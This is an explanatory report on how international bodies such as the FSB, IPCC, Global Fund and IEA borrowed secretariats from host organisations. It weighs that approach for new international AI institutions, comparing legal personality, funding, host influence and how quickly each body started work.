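# Hosted secretariats: starting international AI institutions inside existing organisations

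## What a secretariat does and how it can be borrowed

A secretariat is the permanent staff who prepare an international body's meetings, draft its papers, keep its records and manage its money. Some international bodies employ these staff themselves, while others borrow them from an existing organisation, the host, which supplies contracts, offices and often legal protection. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate financial rules, has its secretariat inside the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks in Basel. The secretariat of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, works from the headquarters of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in Geneva. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria had staff on World Health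 Organization (WHO) contracts for its first seven years.

Governments that create an international body usually agree on its purpose, its membership and perhaps its chair. Someone must then hire staff, hold the money, sign a lease and call the first meeting. A body that exists only in a summit communiqué can do none of this. It needs legal personality, which is the capacity to sign contracts, own property, employ people, and sue and be sued in its own name. Otherwise, it needs to borrow a secretariat from an organisation that has legal personality.

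A secretariat's work is mostly routine administration. The IPCC (2012) lists eleven functions for its secretariat, including preparing documents for sessions, managing a trust fund, helping delegates and experts to travel, and archiving reports and the material behind them. The work also takes few people. The IPCC has listed 14 staff and four interns, and the FSB (2026) reported a headcount of 37.6 at the end of March 2026. A payroll office, a pension scheme and an IT department are a lot to set up for such a small staff.

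Governments sometimes try to do without a secretariat by meeting as an informal network, but this often only postpones the need for one. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) traced what became of several networks that admirers had once called effective, including police networks, and interviewed a dozen negotiators and staff members. Many of the networks had since set up or enlarged independent secretariats, and many had obtained legal protection for their staff and assets.

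### What a host can lend

WHO hosts four health partnerships. Its staff manual describes what it lends them as its "administrative, fiduciary and legal framework", a phrase that covers many separate things.

The host first provides an employment contract on its own terms, so a recruit gets a known salary scale and somewhere to take a grievance. The contract comes with a pension, and a mid-career official at a central bank or a ministry has reason to refuse a job without a settled one. The host also runs payroll, which in an international office can involve expensive complications. The BIS, for instance, reimburses its American staff for the US income tax they owe, to keep their pay on a par with their colleagues'. For those working at the FSB, this cost 1.6 million Swiss francs in the year to March 2026, about a tenth of the FSB's recorded expenses.

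A host can provide offices, meeting rooms, computers and security. It can also provide procurement, meaning the rules and purchasing staff that a body needs before it can properly buy even a translation contract. The host may provide these services free, as the BIS does for the FSB, or sell them. *Managing the risks involved in phasing out the Administrative Service Agreement* (2008), a report by the Global Fund's inspector general, counted 33 services that the Fund had bought from WHO, some at a fixed charge and others according to use, at an estimated 2.6 million dollars for 2008.

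A host can also handle a new institution's finances. WHO, for example, receives donors' money on behalf of a partnership it hosts, records it in a dedicated account and makes all the payments. A donor government can therefore pay an organisation whose auditors it already knows, instead of a newly created one.

Privileges and immunities, the protections that states grant to international organisations and their staff, such as exemption from local tax and lawsuits, are harder to arrange quickly. A UN inspection report available from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, examined how they apply at headquarters to visas, taxation, freedom of movement and security. A new organisation has to obtain all this from states. The statute of an Advisory Centre that UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, has been preparing grants the centre immunities but also provides for a further agreement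 with the country where it is based. Borrowed staff can be covered by the host organisation's privileges and immunities at once. For example, FSB staff employed by the BIS pay no Swiss income tax on their salaries.

Finally, a partnership can borrow its host's reputation. A health ministry will probably open a letter from WHO sooner than one from a partnership it has never heard of. This also puts the host's reputation at risk, and WHO protects its name closely. A partnership it hosts must keep its website within the WHO domain, and the copyright notice on the partnership's publications names WHO.

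The parties normally set out these terms in a hosting agreement, a contract or memorandum covering what the host provides, who pays, who directs the staff and how the arrangement ends. The FSB's agreement with the BIS runs for renewable five-year terms. WHO uses generic terms for its partnerships, with at least six months' notice on either side. The IPCC's secretariat rests on a 1989 memorandum between the WMO and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the two agencies that founded the panel. In comments that the IPCC (2012) put before its member governments, the agencies pointed out that only they, not the panel, could amend the secretariat's terms of reference.

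### Four degrees of borrowing

Bodies borrow to different degrees, which can be distinguished by whether they have their own governing members and whether they have legal personality.

A programme run by the host is at one end of the range. Outsiders may advise or contribute money, but the host's managers decide what the programme does. WHO reserves the term "formal partnership" for arrangements with a board or steering committee that decides on direction, workplans and budgets. This is a sensible way to distinguish a hosted body from a programme.

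A hosted body without legal personality has such a board but cannot sign agreements in its own name. Under WHO's hosting terms for the Stop TB Partnership, a partnership's legal identity derives from WHO, and the secretariat can make binding agreements or receive donor funding only because of that relationship. The IPCC is also a hosted body of this kind. According to *Organization*, an older page on the IPCC's website, the panel has 195 member countries, whose governments take the main decisions in plenary sessions. But UNEP and the WMO regard the panel as a joint body of their two organisations. In 2012 they objected to a draft that, in their view, presented the IPCC as an independent intergovernmental body to which they merely supplied administrative services.

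A hosted body with legal personality can sign contracts and appear in court while the host still employs the people who do its work. The FSB, which governments established in April 2009 without legal personality, reached this position in January 2013, when it became an association under Swiss law. The FSB (2018) described the change as part of a gradual approach to turning itself into an institution. The Global Fund had legal personality from the start, as a Swiss foundation created in January 2002, but its staff belonged to WHO. In a statement reproduced in Aidspan's *Investigation of Global Fund Secretariat*, Kenneth Langford, then WHO's director of internal oversight, told the Fund's board that they "are WHO staff members" and that WHO's internal controls applied to them.

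Legal personality can mean little in practice. The FSB has no assets, so anyone who won a lawsuit against it would be unlikely to collect. Personality under one country's law also differs from personality under international law. Leiden Law Blog's *Does the Secretariat of the Arctic Council have an international legal personality* discusses a hard case, a secretariat whose terms of reference provide for legal personality only in Norway. That secretariat signed a host country agreement with Norway in 2013, which suggests that Norway, at least, accepts that it has more than personality under Norwegian law.

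At the far end, a standalone body has its own legal status, staff, budget and administration. The Global Fund became one on 1 January 2009, when it took over its own human resources, finance, procurement and computing, as it had announced (Global Fund, 2008).

| Body | Legal personality | Who decides | Who employs the staff | Who pays | Degree of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | None of its own | Member governments in plenary | WMO and UNEP | WMO, UNEP and voluntary contributions | Hosted, without legal personality |
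| FSB | Swiss association since 2013 | Members in plenary, by consensus | BIS, apart from a few loans | BIS, almost entirely | Hosted, with legal personality |
| Global Fund, 2002–2008 | Swiss foundation | Its own board | WHO | The Fund, which bought WHO's services | Hosted, with legal personality |
| Global Fund, since 2009 | Swiss foundation | Its own board | The Fund | The Fund | Standalone |

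### Who decides, who employs, who pays

The three middle columns of the table are easy to confuse, but they cover separate questions, and the answers differ in each of the three hosted arrangements. The organisation that pays the staff sometimes also runs the secretariat, but not always.

The BIS both employs the FSB's secretariat staff and provides most of its funding. In the year to March 2026 it covered 14.9 million of the 15.2 million Swiss francs in direct costs, about 98%, and it also provided free offices. But according to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, the plenary is the FSB's sole decision-making body, and the BIS is one member among many. The plenary appoints the Secretary General, who under the *Articles of Association of the Financial Stability Board* (2025) owes duty "entirely to the FSB". The BIS lists the FSB among independent associations that have no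 direct reporting links to it.

WHO employed the early Global Fund's staff, and the Fund paid WHO for its services. The IPCC divides these roles further. The WMO and UNEP each fund one senior post, and governments add voluntary contributions. The governments on the panel decide its annual budget in plenary and set its programme of work, but they lack an employer's ordinary authority over the Secretary who carries it out. The Secretary answers to the heads of the WMO and UNEP, and the panel's elected chair only gives "input" to the Secretary's appraisal, through the two agencies' procedures.

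These formal answers do not settle who has influence. An employer who writes staff appraisals can influence their work even without a vote. But finding out whether a host is steering a body still requires asking which of the three powers it is using.

Secondment makes it harder to say who employs a secretariat's staff. In the strict sense, it is the loan of an employee who stays on the lending organisation's payroll. WHO defines it as a three-way agreement under which the employee keeps employment rights with the lender while working under WHO's staff rules. According to the FSB's website, most of its secretariat is on secondment from member authorities. However, its accounts show that secretariat staff have contracts with the BIS, and that other organisations supplied just one of the 37.6 posts at the end of March 2026. Both could be true if officials draw a BIS salary but keep a right to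 return to their central bank. The practical difference is large, because a body that depends on secondees in the strict sense loses them when the lending government changes its mind.

### Why the question arises for AI

Governments have been creating international AI bodies faster than they have been staffing them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts and must write an annual report. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support. He says they were also unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's office for digital technology, and looked to a group of UN agencies instead. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation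 and Science relies on national institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), to write its papers. The network has ten members, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The alternative to borrowing a secretariat is to build a new organisation. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries agreed on 16 July 2026 to found an independent intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai. China had proposed it a year earlier, and TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) noted that no country had formally announced membership before the signing. A year from proposal to signing is quick for a treaty, but signatures do not provide a working staff. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a less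 encouraging precedent. It opened for signature in September 2024 and had 21 signatories in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists a ratification only for the European Union and no date of entry into force for any signatory.

AI keeps advancing while governments ratify treaties. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, warned in a statement carried by Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that AI capabilities are "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". The UN panel must report every year, whereas an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years. A body with an annual deadline would miss two reports if it spent its first two years on administrative work such as pension rules.

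Writers on AI governance have given more thought to what new institutions should do than to where their staff should be based. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, collected forty-nine proposals for new bodies and sorted them into seven models. It lists the IPCC, the FSB and the Global Fund as common examples of three different models. All three began inside another organisation, but the review leaves the choice of host to further research.

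Four criteria can be used to compare borrowing a secretariat with building one. Speed is the time between the political decision to create a body and its first useful work. Legitimacy is the willingness of governments, experts and the public, including those who distrust the host, to accept what the body produces. Control by the host is how much the host's rules and priorities slow or change the body's work. Ease of separation depends on how much money, time and staff the body would lose by leaving the host.

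The same borrowed arrangement can do well on one test and badly on another. A borrowed pension scheme helps a new body recruit in its first months. But six years after the Global Fund began, as it prepared to leave WHO, its inspector general listed the replacement pension fund among the high risks of the whole operation.

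## The hosting agreement: the Financial Stability Board at the Bank for International Settlements

The FSB's secretariat has worked from the BIS's premises in Basel since before the FSB existed, when it served a smaller body called the Financial Stability Forum. Because the FSB has never left its host, it has never had to find a replacement for the BIS's pension fund.

### From Forum to Board

Finance officials from the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, created the Forum in February 1999, after a financial crisis in Asia. Lombardi (2011), in *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board*, traces the idea to a report by Hans Tietmeyer, then president of Germany's central bank. Separate authorities watched separate parts of the financial system, and none had the information to judge risks building up across the whole. Tietmeyer recommended that they meet regularly. The meetings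 needed only a very small secretariat, which the BIS housed.

The Forum left out most of the countries that were supposed to adopt the standards it promoted. In November 2008, during a worse crisis, G20 leaders demanded that it admit more emerging economies. At their London summit in April 2009 they replaced it with the FSB, which the rest of the G20, Spain and the European Commission joined. With an office already running, the FSB held its first meeting in Basel that June. But the leaders gave it no legal form, and its Charter was a non-binding memorandum among the members. Ngaire Woods of Oxford University, speaking at an event transcribed in Brookings' *Assessing the Financial Stability Board* (2011), said that the FSB had been created by a press release and could probably be disbanded by another.

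A body without legal personality cannot employ anyone, so the whole secretariat was on loan. According to Lombardi, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the BIS kept paying the people they lent, while officials from national authorities moved temporarily onto the BIS payroll. Svein Andresen, the FSB's Secretary General at the time, told the Brookings audience that he had about 20 people, three and a half times as many as three years earlier, which implies a staff of about six in 2008. He saw advantages in the rotation but said people left too soon for the FSB to build institutional memory.

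The event launched the findings of a panel of academics, former ministers and former central bankers. Brookings' *Recommendations from the High-Level Panel* (2011) called for the FSB to hire a much larger staff directly and to adopt a flexible corporate form under national law. Within two months, G20 leaders meeting in Cannes agreed to put the FSB on a lasting footing, and a high-level working group began to review the options.

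### The choices of June 2012

The FSB's *Report to the G20 Los Cabos Summit* (2012) gives the results in short numbered paragraphs, with little argument. The arguments are easier to find in earlier advice. Lombardi's paper compares the possible legal forms. In *A Medium Term (5-10 Year) Vision for the Financial Stability Board* (2012), Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor who co-chaired a council of financial experts, told an FSB roundtable in Mexico City what the council had learned from studying thirteen international organisations.

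The report rejected a treaty organisation "at this juncture". A treaty would have given the FSB international legal status and immunities. But Lombardi pointed out that only states could have joined, whereas the FSB's members are ministries, central banks and regulators. Each country would have had to ratify the treaty, at a pace nobody could predict, and every later member would have had to accede to it. The international associations of insurance supervisors and securities regulators, which were already members, could hardly have signed because they exist under national law. There was still a serious case for a treaty. The Brookings panel wanted membership eventually open to any willing national authority, since the FSB's standards are also meant for countries without a seat, and some panellists thought this would require a treaty.

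The report recommended an association under Swiss law instead. The FSB could have stayed as it was, and Lombardi saw some merit in that, because a body without a legal form can change its membership as it likes. But it could not have signed agreements with its suppliers or the Swiss government, and it would have continued to depend on others to hire staff. Scott thought a separate Swiss entity would be easiest, since the secretariat was already in Switzerland and Swiss law could give it a legal identity without a treaty. There was also a model at the BIS, which hosts the secretariats of two other independent associations, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors and the International Association of Deposit Insurers. The insurance supervisors had already organised under the Swiss Civil Code.

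Being an association would not have given the FSB immunities. As Lombardi had warned, the staff of a body under national law pay tax like anyone else unless the state agrees otherwise. So the FSB relied on the BIS for this protection too, by operating under the bank's headquarters agreement, which sets out its privileges in Switzerland. The FSB planned to consider after about five years whether it needed its own agreement.

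The report recommended that the FSB charge members no fee and rely on the BIS for its "entire funding". Scott had urged a gradual move to regular dues, perhaps equal for all members at first, with a reserve fund. He argued that separation from the BIS would let the FSB speak to a wider audience than central banks, but conceded that dividing up the dues would be difficult. A fee would probably have led several dozen institutions to argue over their shares, and the BIS was already paying. Instead of an independent income, the report proposed a multi-year contract so that both organisations could plan with some certainty.

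The FSB presented the decision against a treaty, its reliance on the BIS's immunities and the absence of a fee as temporary. All three have continued past the first two terms of the contract.

### The terms of the contract

On 28 January 2013 the FSB's members met in Zurich and adopted articles of association, and the FSB signed its agreement with the BIS the same day. The FSB (2013) announced that the new status would bring "greater financial autonomy" while keeping strong links with the BIS. The FSB gained no income of its own, so the two aims are compatible only if autonomy means knowing next year's budget in advance.

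The FSB's accounts for the year to March 2026 describe the main terms. The agreement had an initial term of five years and renews automatically for further five-year terms unless either party gives at least one year's notice before a term expires. The BIS funds the FSB within a five-year budget framework, and the FSB sends it a budget proposal each year. The BIS also supplies offices, meeting rooms, equipment, computing, accounting and personnel administration free of charge. If someone sues the FSB over its ordinary business, the BIS is only required to make "reasonable efforts" to support it.

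The current term ends in January 2028. To end the agreement then, either side would have to give notice by January 2027, which is less than two months away as of early December 2026. If neither does, the agreement continues to January 2033. Although renewal is automatic, the BIS's board still agreed to the current term on 16 September 2021, four months before the notice deadline and sixteen months before the term began.

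### What notice would take away

In 2025–26 the BIS paid 14.932 million Swiss francs, or 98%, of the FSB's direct costs and supplied 36.8 of its 38.0 average staff. The IMF and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority contributed the rest, worth 279,000 francs. About 91% of the spending went on staff, and another 641,000 francs went on their travel.

These figures leave out the premises and administrative services, because the FSB does not record free services as an expense. The real subsidy is therefore larger than the accounts show, but the difference cannot be calculated from them. The FSB publishes no balance sheet because it has no assets or debts. The BIS and the other employers carry the pension obligations to its staff on their own books.

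If the BIS gave notice in January 2027, the FSB would keep its members, its Charter and its legal personality. It could sign a lease or hire an accountant in its own name, but it would have no money to pay for either. It would have a year to find:

- about 15 million francs a year, plus the cost of everything that now comes free
- an employer, a salary scale and a pension scheme for nearly all its staff
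- offices, meeting rooms and computer systems
- a new basis for its staff's exemption from Swiss income tax, which they now have as BIS employees

The FSB would also have to change its own rules. Its Charter places the secretariat "in Basel at the BIS", and its articles of association name the BIS as the funder. Only the Plenary, the assembly of all members, can amend these documents, and it decides by consensus.

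Split equally among the 25 member jurisdictions, the direct costs of 2025–26 come to about 608,000 francs each, which a finance ministry could afford without much trouble. Agreeing on the split within a year and getting the money into 25 public budgets would be harder. The FSB has no reserves to cover a delay, and the contributions it received from other members in 2025–26 would pay for about a week of its work.

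The BIS is still unlikely to give notice. The governors of the French, German and Italian central banks sit both on its board and in the FSB's Plenary, so they would be ending support for a body they help to run. The FSB's main weakness is that it has no reserves to draw on if the BIS proposes even a smaller budget, whereas a hosted body with six months' costs saved could at least argue against the cut.

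### Who holds which power

The FSB's funding and payroll make it look like a department of the BIS, and Scott said in 2012 that it effectively operated as "an arm or extension" of its host. But the Charter and the articles distribute authority quite differently from the funding.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the Secretary General? | The Plenary, on the Chair's proposal, for a renewable five-year term | Charter |
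| Who selects the other staff? | The Secretary General | Charter |
| Who employs them? | The BIS, apart from a few secondees | Agreement with the BIS |
| Who pays? | The BIS (98% of direct costs in 2025–26), with small contributions from other members | Agreement and articles |
| Who directs the work? | The Chair, following the Plenary's directions | Charter |
| Who is liable if the FSB loses a lawsuit? | The FSB, up to the value of its assets, which is zero; its members are not liable | Articles |
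| Who carries the pension obligations? | The BIS and the other employers | Accounts |

This arrangement, in which one body's members set the work and another organisation employs the staff, is usually called dual governance. The main safeguard is the Secretary General's duty to the FSB alone, which the articles lay down. The FSB's Charter extends this duty to the rest of the secretariat, but that extension is weaker, because the Charter is not legally binding, whereas their employment contracts with the BIS are.

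Control of appointments probably does more to protect the FSB. The BIS does not choose the Secretary General, who picks the staff. The BIS's General Manager holds one of the Plenary's 70 seats. Under the consensus rule, he can object to a decision, as any member can, but he cannot push one through against the other members. The Chair and Secretary General need the Plenary's approval before they commit the FSB legally.

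The Plenary also approves the budget, with advice from a standing committee on resources that the members set up in 2012 to give the FSB autonomy in using its money. The members can decide how to divide the budget between, say, crypto-assets and bank failures, but they cannot make it larger unless the BIS agrees or they contribute money themselves. The committee's tasks under the Charter include finding ways for the FSB to raise money independently, to supplement what the BIS gives, but judging by the accounts, the FSB has raised little this way.

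Legal personality has had at least one practical use. It allowed the FSB to found the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which the FSB could not have done if it had existed only under a memorandum among ministries and central banks. The foundation is a Swiss body that promotes a worldwide system of codes for identifying the parties to financial transactions. The FSB appointed its first board and can still remove directors.

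Under the 2013 articles, the BIS funds the FSB through a renewable multi-year agreement, supplemented by voluntary contributions from members. The FSB amended the annexed list of members in 2015, 2018 and 2020, but did not change the funding clause or the Secretary General's duty. Members seem content to depend on the BIS, or at least seem to prefer it to paying a fee.

### The charge of central bank bias

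The BIS belongs to central banks, but the FSB is supposed to coordinate finance ministries and market regulators as well. Critics have therefore suspected the FSB of host capture, meaning that its agenda or decisions favour the host's priorities.

In a 2011 paper, Lombardi noted that the BIS's General Manager, then Jaime Caruana, chaired the FSB committee that assessed weaknesses in the financial system, and that its findings were the basis for the members' discussions. Finance ministries had no seats on the Steering Committee, which managed the agenda between plenary meetings. The FSB had no set rules for choosing its Chair, which Lombardi attributed partly to a central banking culture of "discretion and informality". The paper recommended recruiting from a wider range of institutions to counteract the secretariat's location in Basel and any impression that central bankers were in charge.

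All this shows that central bankers had influence, but not that it came from the BIS, since the members themselves chose the committee chairs and the Steering Committee. In January 2012 they added eleven seats to the Steering Committee and brought finance ministries onto it, with the BIS still as host. Central banks would also have great weight in the FSB if its secretariat were housed elsewhere. In the list of Plenary members for March 2026, central banks and monetary authorities hold 25 of the 57 seats that belong to individual countries and Hong Kong, finance ministries hold 21 and separate regulators hold 11. All five of the FSB's chairs, from Mario Draghi to Andrew Bailey, held senior posts at central banks when they took the job.

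Andresen gave a further reply at the Brookings event, saying that the members agree the policies and the secretariat only helps with the drafting, so there was little point in lobbying his staff. He had a reason to play down his office's influence, and whoever writes the first draft usually has some influence. Still, a finding of host capture would need evidence that the BIS had bent an FSB decision to its own purposes, and the critics of 2011 and 2012 did not point to any such decision.

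The secretariat's location in Basel may affect where its staff come from more than its host does. In March 2026, 72% of the secretariat came from Europe, 14% from the Americas and 14% from Asia, which leaves nobody from Africa. Under the FSB's Charter, the Secretary General is to pay due regard to geographic balance. The Brookings panel thought the part-time post of Chair was also more likely to attract candidates who lived close to headquarters. An independent secretariat in Basel would face the same difficulty.

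### Too few people for the job

The other complaint in 2011 was that the FSB had too few staff. Lombardi counted 19, against a few hundred in the IMF department that deals with financial stability. A secretariat too small to do its own analysis has to rely on papers from the largest central banks, ministries and international organisations, which can then shape the agenda to suit themselves. On this view, a small secretariat leaves the FSB more exposed to its strongest members than to its host.

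Peter Sands, then chief executive of the bank Standard Chartered, warned the Brookings audience against reforming the FSB too much. He said it was valuable because its members had real, informal arguments, while in so many international committees officials read out prepared statements. Woods made the related point that national regulators who knew the limits of their own systems were fitting those systems together from the bottom up, as critics of the IMF had long asked. A large permanent staff could weaken this bottom-up approach.

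Since then the secretariat has roughly doubled, and the BIS has paid for nearly all of the growth. The Charter of 2012 also requires an adequate share of staff to be on open-ended contracts, to preserve institutional memory. The Brookings panel had wanted the FSB to hire staff directly. The BIS signs the contracts instead, but the panel still got much of what it wanted. Growth has stopped for now. In 2025–26, average headcount fell from 40 to 38 and total costs fell by 2.8%.

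The FSB's 38 staff support four standing committees and six regional groups that reach about 70 further jurisdictions, and the FSB issued 32 publications in the year. That is a lot for an office of this size, but whether it needs more staff depends on what members want from it. Hosting alone does not limit the number of staff, because the articles let any member contribute money or staff at any time. In 2025–26, only the BIS, the IMF and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority did so.

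### Slowing reform

The FSB's recommendations matter only if countries carry them out. South Africa, as president of the G20 in 2025, asked for a review of fifteen years of monitoring. The FSB's interim report, *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), found a "worrisome slowdown" in implementation. Implementation of Basel III, the set of bank capital rules that followed the 2008 crisis, is still incomplete after nearly two decades. Reforms to money market funds and other investment funds are patchy. Reform of derivatives trading is largely complete, but no further member jurisdiction had introduced comprehensive trade reporting in the previous five years.

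The interim report described the pattern but did not explain it. In March 2026 the FSB (2026) announced that the next phase would look for root causes, and it published a further report in October (Bank of Japan, 2026).

Hosting is a poor explanation for the pattern in the interim report. The BIS housed and largely funded the secretariat both when reform was moving quickly and when it slowed, so hosting alone cannot account for the change. Countries have also been uneven in applying standards written outside Basel. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, which has its own legal status under Spanish law, found this when it reviewed how countries were applying its recommendations on crypto-assets.

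National politics explains the FSB's difficulties better than hosting does. In 2011 Sands credited the FSB with the push that produced Basel III, but complained that countries, including his own, were already moving towards their own versions of the rules. Scott warned the following year that coordination tends to give way to domestic interests as the memory of a crisis fades. The FSB cannot stop this because its decisions are not binding, and a standalone FSB would have had the same problem. Andresen had made a similar point at Brookings, saying that legal personality would help with organisation but would not bring enforcement powers, which he did not think countries would ever grant to an international body.

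Hosting could still affect monitoring. Andresen called checking on implementation "phenomenally labor-intensive", and said that even the IMF and the World Bank, with far more people, could not do enough of it. For nine of the twelve lesser reforms listed in the interim report, the latest information dated from 2022. Most countries had reported those reforms complete, so there may have been little reason to ask again. But a secretariat of 38 people also has to choose what to check, and its size depends on a budget that the BIS funds.

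The review was not ideally placed to pursue that possibility. Its chairman, Randal Quarles, was not a current FSB member but had previously chaired the FSB. One of the four Plenary members who assisted him was Pablo Hernández de Cos, the General Manager of the BIS.

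## Speed: how long hosted and standalone bodies take to start work

The FSB took either two months or nearly four years to start, depending on whether its first meeting or its legal personality counts as the beginning. A comparison with standalone bodies therefore needs several dates for each one:

- the political decision, when governments publicly commit themselves to creating the body
- the first governing meeting, when its members or board can take decisions
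- the first staff
- the first real output, meaning something that outsiders can use or have to obey, such as a grant award, a scientific assessment or a binding rule
- legal personality

These events can happen in almost any order. The Global Fund had people working for it before it had a board, and the FSB issued standards on bankers' pay more than three years before it could sign a contract.

The political decision is the hardest step to put a date on. Diplomats negotiated over chemical weapons for many years before governments signed a treaty banning them in January 1993, whereas a summit communiqué usually follows much shorter negotiations. Comparisons that start from the signature leave out the years of negotiation and so make treaty bodies look faster than they were.

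### The steps before a treaty body can work

Governments usually create a standalone organisation by negotiating and signing a treaty. Each signatory then ratifies it, often after a vote in parliament, and the treaty enters into force once enough have ratified. The organisation also needs its own staff rules and a seat agreement with the country where it will have its offices, which settles its taxes and immunities there.

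The wait for ratification is the easiest part of the delay to measure. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a table from a group that campaigns on intellectual property, covers 50 agreements. The median wait was 3.56 years for the 29 on intellectual property and 1.86 years for the other 21. The intellectual property agreements took longer even though they typically needed only five countries to join, compared with 20 for the others. These figures understate the risk of delay because they leave out treaties that never entered into force.

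| Step for a treaty body | What a host changes |
|---|---|
| Negotiation | Shortens it, since rules on staff, money and immunities already exist |
| Signature | Makes it unnecessary if a summit or the host's own council can create the body |
| Ratification | Makes it unnecessary if the body has no treaty of its own |
| Entry into force | Makes it unnecessary on the same condition |
| Seat agreement | Postpones it, because the host's agreement covers the staff |
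| Staff rules, payroll and pensions | Removes the task for as long as the hosting lasts |

Hosting also adds two steps, because the host has to consent and the parties have to negotiate a hosting agreement.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries founded after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, had both a host organisation and its own treaty. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, proposed a joint energy group in a speech in London on 12 December 1973. Thirteen governments discussed it in Washington in February 1974, and officials worked out the details in Brussels from March to November. On 15 November the council of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of 24 industrial countries, created the agency as an autonomous body within the OECD. Three days later sixteen governments signed the treaty, and the agency's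 board met for the first time.

According to the IEA's history of its own founding, the OECD already had staff, buildings, legal status and immunities, so a new agency inside it could expect to start work immediately. If the OECD had refused to host the agency, the negotiators would have had to consider adding treaty articles to formally create an organisation, give it legal personality and protect its secretariat.

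Although the OECD hosted the International Energy Agency, its members still needed a treaty because they wanted legally binding commitments to hold oil stocks and share oil in an emergency. The treaty entered into force only on 19 January 1976, fourteen months after the signing, but members avoided the wait by applying it provisionally from the day they signed. Treaty law allows governments to do this whether or not the new body has a host.

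The choice of the OECD as host nearly delayed the IEA. The OECD council had to decide unanimously, although a country could abstain without blocking a decision. France, where the OECD has its headquarters, had stayed out of the Brussels talks and could have vetoed the agency. According to the IEA's history, it was not clear that the decision would pass until shortly before the vote. France, Finland and Greece abstained, and the decision passed.

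### The Global Fund's first year

The Global Fund grew out of a political campaign in 2001. In April, at an African summit in Abuja, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for a "war chest" against AIDS. The UN General Assembly supported the idea in June, and G8 leaders backed it in Genoa in July.

Planning started the same month. According to the Global Fund's *Transitional Working Group*, nearly 40 representatives of developing countries, donors, charities, companies and UN agencies met three times before the end of the year. The Global Fund's *First Meeting of the Transitional Working Group* (2001), the report of the October meeting in Brussels, refers to working methods and a paper on principles that a support secretariat had already prepared. By mid-December the group had adopted seven papers, including ones on governance, legal questions and the handling of money, according to the Global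 Fund's *Third Meeting of the Transitional Working Group* (2001). The group left other papers, such as the guidelines for countries' proposals, for the new board to settle.

The Global Fund's board first met on 28 and 29 January 2002, with much of the administration unfinished. *First Board Meeting* (2002) shows that the World Bank, which was to hold the Fund's money, had not thoroughly reviewed the draft agreement. The secretariat was still waiting for WHO to describe its services and their cost, and talks with the Swiss government about a special legal status had only begun. The board went ahead anyway. It asked for a short, simple agreement with the World Bank to cover the first phase, and told its chair and vice-chair to make interim arrangements to continue WHO's support.

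On the second day, the Fund invited countries to apply for grants (Mantell, 2002). It already had $1.9 billion in pledges and planned to award its first grants in April (International Information Programs, *Global Anti-Disease Fund Ready for Business*, 2002).

The Fund and WHO signed their services agreement on 24 May, nearly four months after the first board meeting and a month after the first awards. The hosting therefore began informally, between people who expected to reach terms. Such a start is probably easier with a UN agency than with a commercial landlord. The Global Fund's inspector general later wrote that people had expected the secretariat to be small at that point.

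In July, Clare Short, Britain's development minister, told Parliament in a written answer that recipients would get the money they had been awarded once they had agreed arrangements for managing and monitoring it (Hansard, 2002). The Global Fund started paying out by the end of the year. When it announced in 2008 that it was leaving WHO, the Fund credited the services agreement with letting it start quickly and finance programmes in less than a year.

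GAO's *Global Health* (2003), an audit by the investigative arm of the US Congress, confirms much of this account. By April 2003 the Fund had 63 staff and had approved 153 proposals in 81 countries, worth about 1.5 billion dollars over their first two years. Staff of both organisations told the auditors that the WHO agreement had allowed a quick start but had slowed the next stage. The Fund had to hire a firm in each country to check that recipients could handle the money, and both WHO and the Fund had to approve the contracts, which delayed some of them by as much as eight weeks.

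WHO was far from the only cause of delay. GAO's staff visited four countries and found that in three, the national committees responsible for grants were not working as the Fund intended. One committee member said the committee went about six months without meeting while it waited for guidance from the Fund. In another country, a dispute over where to deposit the money held up the first grant agreement. A standalone Fund would have had the same problems, and possibly worse ones if it had needed to recruit staff without WHO's help.

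The Fund saved time without WHO's help by being a Swiss foundation, which needed no treaty, and by having the World Bank hold its money. Through WHO, it could offer staff the tax and employment advantages of an international organisation from the start. The Fund did not sign a headquarters agreement with Switzerland until December 2004, almost three years after its board first met. Without WHO, it could have hired people on ordinary Swiss terms in the meantime, but experienced UN officials might well have refused those terms.

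### Fast and slow starts compared

The table below compares four hosted bodies with five standalone ones. For the treaty bodies, the starting date is usually the day governments agreed or signed a text, so the time measured excludes the negotiations that came before.

| Body | Starting date | First governing meeting | First staff | First real output | Legal personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
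| **Hosted** | | | | | |
| IEA | December 1973, US proposal | November 1974 | OECD secretariat | Binding rules on oil stocks, November 1974 | That of the OECD |
| IPCC | May 1987, WMO resolution | November 1988 | Supplied by WMO and UNEP | First assessment, 1990 | None |
| Global Fund | July 2001, G8 summit | January 2002 | Support secretariat in 2001, then WHO contracts | First grants approved, April 2002 | January 2002 |
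| FSB | April 2009, G20 summit | June 2009 | Inherited from the Forum | Standards on bankers' pay, September 2009 | January 2013 |
| **Standalone** | | | | | |
| International Monetary Fund | July 1944, text agreed | March 1946 | Its own, from 1946 | Lending, 1947 | December 1945 |
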